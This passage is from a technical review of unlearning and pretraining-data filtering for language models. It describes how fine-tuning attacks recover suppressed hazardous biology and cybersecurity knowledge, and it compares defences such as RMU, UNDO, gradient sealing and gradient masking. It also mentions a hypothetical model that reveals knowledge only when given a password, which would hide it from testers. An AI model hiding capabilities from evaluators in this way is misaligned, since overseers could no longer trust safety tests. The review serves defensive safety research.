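of the lost accuracy. This looks like clear evidence of suppression, but fine-tuning might have raised the score of any model. To find out, the researcher puts a model that never saw the material through the same fine-tuning. She should do the same with the original model, since practice may improve its score too.

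| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 68% |
| Unlearned | 28% | 58% |
| Never trained on the material | 26% | 31% |

Fine-tuning raised the never-trained model's score by only 5 points, so it explains little of the unlearned model's 30-point rise. The unlearned model reached 58%, recovering 73% of the gap between the never-trained model's 31% and the other comparison model's 68%. If the never-trained model had reached 55%, the unlearned model's 58% would be almost no evidence of hidden knowledge.

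This can happen with real benchmarks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU, a dataset created after the model's release. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. It can't have known the answers, so the questions must share patterns that help it guess.

Deeb and Roger ran the same check on their invented birth years. The model never trained on those years reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The 31.2% is the best result from several training settings, which inflates it slightly, but they chose the recovery figures the same way. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) also used such a control. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50% accuracy, while models treated with many unlearning methods recovered.

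The control has to be a model that was never trained on the material, even during pretraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that accuracy could be restored even in a retrained model, because it had kept what it learned during pretraining. The control should also be about as capable as the unlearned model, since a weaker one might gain less from the same fine-tuning.

Few groups can afford to retrain a large language model, so researchers can instead use invented facts, an older model that predates the facts, or small models trained on filtered data. Invented facts cost the least, but researchers must first teach them to the model, and the birth-year results suggest that such facts are easier to remove.

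### What else the model has lost

A developer could remove dangerous knowledge by making the whole model useless, so a study also has to measure what the model kept. Most studies report scores on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The average score can hide a large loss in one subject. If one subject fell by 30 points and the others stayed the same, an equally weighted average would fall by only about half a point. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the average fell by 1.5 points, but scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

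This pattern seems to be common. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that removal does the most damage to retained material whose internal representations are closest to those of the forget set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore tests models with questions at increasing distance from the target. For the *Challenger* disaster, these might range from the Space Shuttle programme to unrelated history. Models that had scored well on forgetting and retention in an earlier benchmark did badly on these questions. Some could still answer questions about the target, and many had lost material they should have kept.

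Some loss of related knowledge may be unavoidable, because a model that never read about dangerous viruses would probably know less virology too. The never-trained model is therefore a useful reference here as well. Forgetting can also go too far. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that methods that push down the probability of the unwanted text overshoot and end up further from a model retrained without it. A score far below chance is also a warning sign, because a model that gets only 5% of four-option questions right is probably using its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

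General damage can also make a model seem resistant to fine-tuning, because a broken model may fail to relearn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes general damage from targeted removal by comparing how much the model has changed internally on the forgotten topic and in general. A simpler precaution is to report general ability next to the forget score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both. In one run, unlearning cut accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, but after fine-tuning it rose to 54.6% on held-out facts. Unlearning had also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general ability, from 65.1% to 52.8%, so the method did a lot of general damage and still left most of the cybersecurity knowledge recoverable.

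Researchers should also test whether the model can use the material when it appears in the prompt. They can do this safely by giving the model harmless passages on the same subject and asking questions that the passages answer. If the model fails, it can no longer understand what it reads about that subject, which would be a problem for a vaccine researcher. If it succeeds, a user who already has the dangerous documents can still get help with them. Roger accepts that removal can't prevent this, and O'Brien and colleagues found that even models trained on filtered data could use such information when it was in the prompt.

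### Stating the budget

Recovering knowledge once is enough to show that it is still in the weights, but failed attempts can't show that it is gone, however many there are. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that fine-tuning on some facts would not recover the others. A commenter on Roger's post describes a hypothetical model that recalls the material only when the prompt contains a password, so a tester who doesn't know the password might find nothing.

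A failed attempt to recover a capability may also result from the tester's choice of training settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which its developers designed to resist fine-tuning. After searching a wide range of training settings, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

A test that allows unlimited retraining can't show whether a capability was removed, because with enough examples anyone can teach the facts to any model. A claim of removal therefore makes sense only with stated limits on examples, training steps and computing power. At best, an unlearned model retrained within those limits recovers no more of the material than a model that never saw it would learn.

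The amount of fine-tuning also affects how to interpret a recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on five retain-set examples raised a biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge before fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prompts and propose that studies report an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information the test itself supplies. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold at most about 1,500 bits, so the string that raised the score in Łucki and colleagues' study could in principle have contained the answers. But the researchers had optimised the string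 on fewer than ten examples, so it probably didn't hold the answers to all the other questions.

For the invented model, a useful report would state that the researchers fine-tuned on 628 removed facts for six passes in batches of four, or 942 steps. If each example has 100 tokens and the model has 8 billion parameters, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations for one run. Trying six learning rates multiplies this by six. The report would also give all three models' scores before and after fine-tuning, the damage to neighbouring subjects, and the results with passages in the prompt. Finally, it would say whether the aim was to remove the knowledge or only to make it harder to reach. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) and Deeb and Roger both call for papers to make this clear, each in their own terms.

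## Removing a capability from a trained model

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a trained model on the forget set and, at the same time, on a retain set of material the model should keep. The methods differ mainly in how they use the forget set.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

A model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token, averaged over the text. Ordinary training lowers this number. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, and gradient difference also keeps lowering it on the retain set:

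$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}} .$$

The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the method to remove Korean from a small model they had trained on English and Korean. The loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to between 31 and 35, depending on the learning rate. A model that gave all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. The edited model therefore did much worse on Korean than a uniform guess, because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens.

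The method is also hard to tune. A second experiment tried to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract. At a learning rate of 7 millionths, the model still got 83% of multiplication and division problems right. At 8 millionths, it got 1.5% right, but its accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82% instead of 91%.

Maximum entropy replaces the first term with a penalty for any departure from equal probabilities on the forget set, so it has a natural stopping point. The loss on Korean settled at 12.4, and the loss on English barely changed.

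### Preference-style objectives

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It treats the forget set as rejected replies with no preferred alternative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to text $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's probability, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $r = \pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, NPO pushes against the text $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as strongly as gradient ascent does. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.24 when a passage has fallen to two billionths of its original probability. A 200-token passage reaches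 that point when each token's probability has dropped by only about 10%, so the push weakens early, which protects the rest of the model.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of output probabilities. The researcher picks a layer and draws a random direction $u$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h(t) - h_o(t)\rVert^2 ,$$

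where $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ and $h_o(t)$ is the original model's activation there. On hazardous text, the first term pulls the activation towards the same random vector, whatever the text says. On ordinary text, the second term holds it where it was. The number $c$ sets the length of the random vector, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

After this training, the later layers receive little usable information about a hazardous question, and the model tends to answer with gibberish. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers to the WMDP biology questions directly from the intermediate layers. They got at most 31.8% right with an RMU model, which is not far above chance, and got 48.2% right with a model trained to refuse such questions. By this measure, RMU seems to change the model more deeply than refusal training does.

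### Ten unrelated examples

Fine-tuning suggests the opposite. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned edited versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on ten examples from the retain set, which covers related subjects such as general biology but not the hazardous material.

| Training used to block the knowledge | Original score | After this training | After ten unrelated examples | Share of the loss recovered |
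|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Scores on MMLU fell by less than two points. The ten examples contained none of the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. RMU was also easier to reverse than refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge. (The 62.4% after five examples that Feng and colleagues quote came from the forget set, according to the original table, so the ten-example result is the cleaner evidence.)

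### A shared inhibitor

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model and adds a mechanism that blocks it in certain contexts. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues call this mechanism an inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025). If a single inhibitor blocks the whole forget set, fine-tuning on any part of the set can disable the inhibitor and restore all the blocked knowledge.

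To test this, they tried to create several inhibitors. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training on B and C to keep them, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Because the first stage has to keep B intact, it should produce an inhibitor specific to A. Relearning B should then disable the later inhibitors and bring back C, but not A.

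They applied this to Zephyr-7B, using RMU and the WMDP questions. The table gives accuracy on one part of the questions after fine-tuning on another part, using either the questions themselves or their underlying documents.

| Relearned part | Tested part | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, documents | Layered RMU, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
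| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

As predicted, layering helps in the first three rows, where the tested part was unlearned earlier than the relearned one, and mostly doesn't help in the last three. The same pattern appeared in a toy classifier with two parts, where relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning.

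However, A went through three rounds of unlearning and C only one, so longer treatment could also produce this order. Qian and colleagues say that ordinary unlearning doesn't reach these solutions however long it runs, which counts against that explanation. They infer the inhibitors in Zephyr from its behaviour and have not located them in its weights. They also didn't test fine-tuning on unrelated data, the effect of which most needs explaining.

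Layering offers limited protection in practice. Fine-tuning on documents removes much of its benefit, and anyone with material from part A can still recover the later parts.

### Changes in the dominant components

Xiao and colleagues looked at where unlearning changes the activations. They collected MLP activations from Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest.

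For each direction $v_k$, they compared the activation before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$):

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}.$$

If unlearning moved the activation by 10 units along a direction and relearning moved it back by 9, the recovery is 0.9. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the minor directions were more likely to last.

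They also derived an approximate formula for this difference. After $T$ steps of relearning, the recovery along a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$ is about $1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2 T)$, where $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant direction has recovered 95%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered 3%. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear and assumes that the relearning data have the same dominant directions as the forget set.

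This suggests subtracting the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Doing this alone helps little. The next table shows accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions after relearning. It starts from MLP breaking, a method that pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Method | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|
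| MLP breaking | 55.8% |
| With dominant components removed from the loss | 52.0% |
| With dominant components removed from the weight updates | 37.2% |
| With both | 31.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the method in the third row, an earlier one by Sondej and Yang. But that method also avoids the dominant components, so its success still supports the explanation. The combined version scored 64.7% on MMLU, almost the same as the original model's 65.1%.

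As a control, Xiao and colleagues removed equally many middling or random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no better than in the third row. However, each test probably used fewer than 157 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 4 points. Xiao and colleagues also report how much accuracy rose during relearning, which was 5.7 points with the dominant directions removed and over 17 in the controls. Comparing these rises exaggerates the difference, because the control models started at about 20%, below chance.

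The two explanations are compatible because dominant directions are common to many texts, so a change along them could act as the shared inhibitor. General text probably uses many of the same directions. That might be why ten unrelated examples were enough to reverse RMU, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Why a fresh copy doesn't inherit the capability

Lee and colleagues showed that even perfect behaviour after unlearning does not guarantee that a capability has been removed. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages closely matched those of the English-only model. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, an advantage that its earlier outputs had not revealed.

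They also trained a new network with random weights to match the same outputs, and this one learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The technique is called distillation. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_{w} p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{p_{\text{student}}(w)} ,$$

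averaged over many positions. The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The student trains only on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives every token nearly the same probability when it reads Korean, those outputs contain almost no information about Korean, whatever the teacher's weights still hold. A student that starts from random weights therefore has no knowledge of Korean to recover. Starting from the teacher's old weights would give the student that knowledge, and training it to match the outputs would not require erasing it.

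In practice, no English-only teacher is available, so Lee and colleagues distilled models that they had edited with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU. The students were much harder to retrain on the removed capability than their teachers, and some learned it almost as slowly as a model trained from the start on filtered data. How well the students resist retraining depends on the teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, and its student was less resistant than the other students.

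### UNDO: distilling into a damaged copy

Training a student from random weights is expensive. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, instead starts it from a damaged copy of the edited model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is a set of random starting weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of a random one. Distillation then repairs the copy until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once.

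Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from the edited model (0) to a model trained on filtered data (1). Suppose that after the same retraining, the edited model solves 80% of multiplication problems, the filtered one 20% and the UNDO model 35%. UNDO has then closed 45 points of the 60-point gap between the other two models, so its robustness is 0.75.

Damaging the models more made them more robust, but they also took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, UNDO made a meaningful difference only when $\alpha$ was about 0.55 or higher. At the strongest settings, it matched the filtered model with 60 to 80% of the training steps. These tests were fairly demanding because they used up to 500 steps of retraining and took the best result from ten learning rates.

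The 60 to 80% figure counts training steps, but a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one. Running a teacher of the same size adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, which brings the total to about 80 to 107% of the compute for a full training run. UNDO's clearer advantage is in labeling. By the researchers' count, it needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

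The results on WMDP are weaker. For Gemma-2-2B, the team could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, so they used $\alpha = 0.25$. UNDO made both RMU and maximum entropy harder to reverse, but MMLU fell by about 5 points, and simpler methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. With $\alpha = 0.6$, MMLU stayed at 25%, which is chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation. That is plausible, since the smaller models needed 20 to 35% of their training data at this setting, but nobody has shown it for Gemma. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't measure how close UNDO came to real removal.

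### Tamper-resistant training

Other methods try to make a model's weights resist later fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the loss.

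These methods deal with capabilities that the model already has. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) also aims to stop a released model from learning new ones. The method uses the gates in the model's MLPs, which turn an input $u$ into $u\,\sigma(u)$. Fine-tuning can adjust a gate's weights only in proportion to the slope of this function, which is 0.5 at $u=0$, about −0.03 at −5 and about −0.0004 at −10. A gate with a strongly negative input is therefore hard to retrain.

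The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject.
2. Find the gates whose inputs rose most during this training.
3. Return to the original model and train it to push those inputs below a negative threshold $\tau$, with the penalty $\max(0, u-\tau)^2$, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving normal ones.

In a check on Qwen3.5-2B, the average size of the slope at the chosen gates fell by 24% on the defender's examples, 23% on the attacker's and 11% on ordinary text. The seal is therefore selective, but it leaves most of the slope in place.

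The main test used TOFU, the dataset of invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five passes on questions about 20 authors it had never seen, then measured how easily it reproduced the answers. When the defender and attacker had different questions about the same authors, the score for Llama-3.2-1B fell from 16.3 without a defence to 12.4 with sealing. The score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.6 to 18.0, while the score for Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, rose from 90.9 to 92.9. When both sides had the same questions, the Qwen score fell from 90.9 to 45.1, but a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's data.

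After the attack, Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on the WMDP biology questions with sealing, 34.8% with plain RMU and 65.4% without any defence. Sealing therefore barely improved on plain RMU. The attack in this test must have been mild, because Łucki and colleagues brought an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6% with ten examples.

### Claims and outside tests

Developers of a defence choose the attacks they test it against, so results from other groups are more informative.

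| Defence | What its developers aimed for or reported | What other groups found |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Resisted most of their attacks, but a few restored the capability completely | Lee and colleagues found no settings that kept the model useful in the time they spent |
| RepNoise | Designed to resist harmful fine-tuning | Deeb and Roger reversed it fully; Lee and colleagues found that it resisted some attacks but not others; Li and colleagues found almost no effect on Llama-3.2-1B |
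| SAM | Designed to make unlearning harder to reverse | Lee and colleagues saw it fail under longer retraining; Xiao and colleagues found small, inconsistent gains; Li and colleagues found it one of the better alternatives to their own method on TOFU |

Groups with rival methods ran most of these outside tests, and they had less reason to tune someone else's defence well. Still, the agreement between their results is hard to dismiss. Qian and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Che and colleagues in which no proposed defence consistently withstood relearning. The favourable results above for Layered Unlearning, the minor-components method, UNDO and gradient sealing all come from the teams that developed those methods.

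### Model sizes and the cost at frontier scale

The evidence that distillation can match filtering comes from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, and the WMDP test of UNDO used a model with 2 billion. The other experiments used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. None of these studies tested a frontier model.

Lee and colleagues don't give a cost for distilling a much larger model, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Distilling Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens took about 7 hours on one H200 graphics processor. If matching a model trained on filtered data took 60 to 80% of Gemma's 2 trillion training tokens, distillation would need about 28,000 to 37,000 processor-hours. A model with 100 times as many active parameters and 10 times as much training data would need 1,000 times that, or 28 to 37 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost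 $56 million to $75 million.

The estimate assumes that the same share of training is enough for a much larger model, which is untested. It also leaves out any further training needed to restore abilities that the model gained from reinforcement learning after pretraining, if distillation doesn't preserve them.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. For them, the main extra work is applying unlearning to the large model first, which is a small addition. But this protects only the smaller model. The large model still has the capability in its weights, so anyone who obtained those weights could probably restore it with a little fine-tuning.

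## Keeping a capability out, or separable, during training

A developer can avoid teaching a large model a dangerous capability by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Alternatively, the developer can train on the material but confine what the model learns from it to a small group of weights, then delete those weights before release.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering has five steps.

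1. Define the target. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, such as laboratory techniques, but not for tendencies such as toxic language.
2. Classify the documents. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of them, so developers often use a cheap word search first and run a classifier only on the documents it flags.
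3. Choose a threshold, the score above which a document is removed.
4. Train the model, replacing the removed text so that the total amount stays the same.
5. Compare the model with an unfiltered twin that has the same design and saw the same amount of text, both before and after fine-tuning on the removed subject.

Lowering the classifier's threshold would miss fewer hazardous documents but remove more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues built finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If 10,000 documents in a million were hazardous, it would remove about 22,300 documents, of which 12,500 would be harmless, and miss 200 hazardous ones.

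Developers should also test the classifier on real training documents. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best of several classifiers on artificial documents. But when the researchers added it to their filter as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than an equivalent model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

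Filtering whole documents also discards harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of small models while preserving knowledge of biology. They used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B to label tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, along with some neighbouring tokens. They then trained a classifier that takes less compute on these labels.

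Filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, medical tokens were replaced with a blank marker. A model trained on unfiltered data could then predict medical text as well as the filtered model using one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, matching the filtered model took about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

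### A test with 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and filtered versions of it on 550 billion tokens each. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers, the forget set for the WMDP biology questions. The strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. A weaker filter used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have removed from the last 50 billion tokens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

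The filtered models scored at chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that doesn't list the answer options. With the options listed, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations related to the target. The researchers found no loss on general tests outside biology.

The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to fine-tuning. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

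The attack used the same 24,453 papers that had supplied the filter's key terms, so the filter suited the test unusually well. The 300 million tokens are also only about 0.05% of the tokens used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

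Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert with a particular paper's abstract but hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstracts. A filtered model with web search could therefore still help someone use dangerous material that it finds online.

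### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on the dangerous material but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues presented a variant, selective gradient masking, in December 2025. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the unwanted subject. They divide the training text into examples marked unwanted, those marked safe, and the rest.

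In an ordinary training step, the model predicts the next tokens, and the software calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. An optimiser then changes all the weights. Selective gradient masking alters this step according to the type of example:

- For a marked unwanted example, the whole model makes the prediction, but the software sets the gradients of all general weights to zero before the update. Only the reserved weights learn from the example.
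- For a marked safe example, the software sets the reserved weights to zero during the prediction. Only the general weights learn, and they learn to work without the reserved ones.
- For any other example, training proceeds as usual and can change every weight.

Suppose a general weight of 1.00 and a reserved weight of 0.20 both have a gradient of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. With simple gradient descent, an ordinary step would subtract 0.05 from each. If the training example is marked as unwanted, the step changes only the reserved weight, which falls to 0.15, and the general weight stays at 1.00. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

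The original version of gradient routing blocked the error signal as it passed back through the activations, which disturbed the learning of other weights. It also let some unwanted examples change weights that stay in the model. Blocking only the weight updates avoids the first problem, and doing this in every layer reduces the second.

### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text was unmarked, the model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. A filter that missed the same 1% left the model better at Spanish. But masking slowed the learning of English, and the final model was only as good at English as the filtered one had been after 80% of its training.

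In the second test, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An existing classifier labelled each article by topic, so the labels contained realistic mistakes. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

Each result is a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training on all the data would have reached the same loss with 38% less computing power. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

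| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty on related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Biology tokens needed to restore the ability | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to related subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they saw more general text in place of what the filter had removed. The cost of masking is therefore larger in comparison with filtering than the 5% suggests. (The paper also gives this figure as 6%.)

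About 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%) were biology text. Restoring the biology capability after masking or strict filtering took about two-thirds of that amount. After RMU, the post-training method that misdirects activations, restoring it took only 13 million tokens.

Masking left the model slightly worse in general, which alone might explain why it relearned biology slowly. To check, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was only as good as the masked model's, and repeated the fine-tuning. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that masking removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

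### Mislabelled documents

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model can learn from it, but masking can limit the damage. In one run, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, about 0.7% of the unmarked amount. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

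They attribute the effect to what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the marked examples have taught the reserved weights some Spanish, unmarked Spanish text also changes mainly those weights. Gradient measurements supported this explanation but didn't fully account for how little Spanish the general weights learned.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage with a related method called GRAM, which adds a separate removable module for each subject. They trained models with 800 million parameters and removed half of the labels. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. On the unwanted subjects, where a lower score is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85.

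Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They found that lowering the filter's threshold to remove more text partly compensated for a weak classifier if the model was large enough, but also made the models worse at everything else.

The tests with Spanish and missing labels favour masking because the researchers chose which labels to withhold regardless of the text's content. A real classifier may consistently miss one kind of dangerous text, such as instructions in unusual wording, leaving the reserved weights with no labelled examples of it. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) deals with monitors with such blind spots, using models of 8 billion parameters, but it routes unwanted behaviour into add-ons to an already trained model,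 so it doesn't test whether knowledge can be confined during the original training.

### Versions with and without the capability

A hospital or a vetted laboratory might need knowledge that a developer withholds from everyone else. Filtering produces one model per training run, so another version requires another run. With masking, the developer can keep a copy from before the deletion, but that copy may not be very capable. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion, because so few weights could learn from biology articles. When the researchers reserved more weights and relaxed the masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

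GRAM handles this trade-off better. Roland and colleagues trained one model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, and updated the general weights about half the time. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The modules added at most 10% to the MLP weights in use, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

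A developer can also get several versions more simply by training one filtered model, then training a separate small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, on each withheld subject. This worked about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, but its performance fell when the researchers switched on several adapters at once. It also had the same problem as filtering when half the labels were missing. It would be easier to adopt than GRAM for a developer with good labels and only one restricted subject.

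### Skills that rest on general science

None of these methods can cleanly remove a skill that consists mostly of ordinary knowledge. If nine of the ten steps in a dangerous procedure are standard laboratory work, filtering out papers about the tenth leaves the model able to help with the other nine, but removing those nine too would make the model useless to most biologists.

In the Wikipedia experiments, even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, set the model back by 7% on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the strict filter set it back by 67%. Masking is more flexible because the model can still learn medicine from an article that also contains some biology. But someone has to decide which text counts as unwanted, and masking offers no way to decide when the same paragraph is useful for both vaccines and weapons. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation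 may be impossible with any method when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap heavily.

### Models that are too small or too capable

A small model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge even when its training data is unfiltered, so its failure after filtering doesn't show that the filter worked. Rathi and Radford tested models below 1.8 billion parameters on medical exam questions and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak for a useful comparison. For the same reason, Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it got 50% of the WMDP biology questions right, well above chance, so there was a capability for filtering to keep out.

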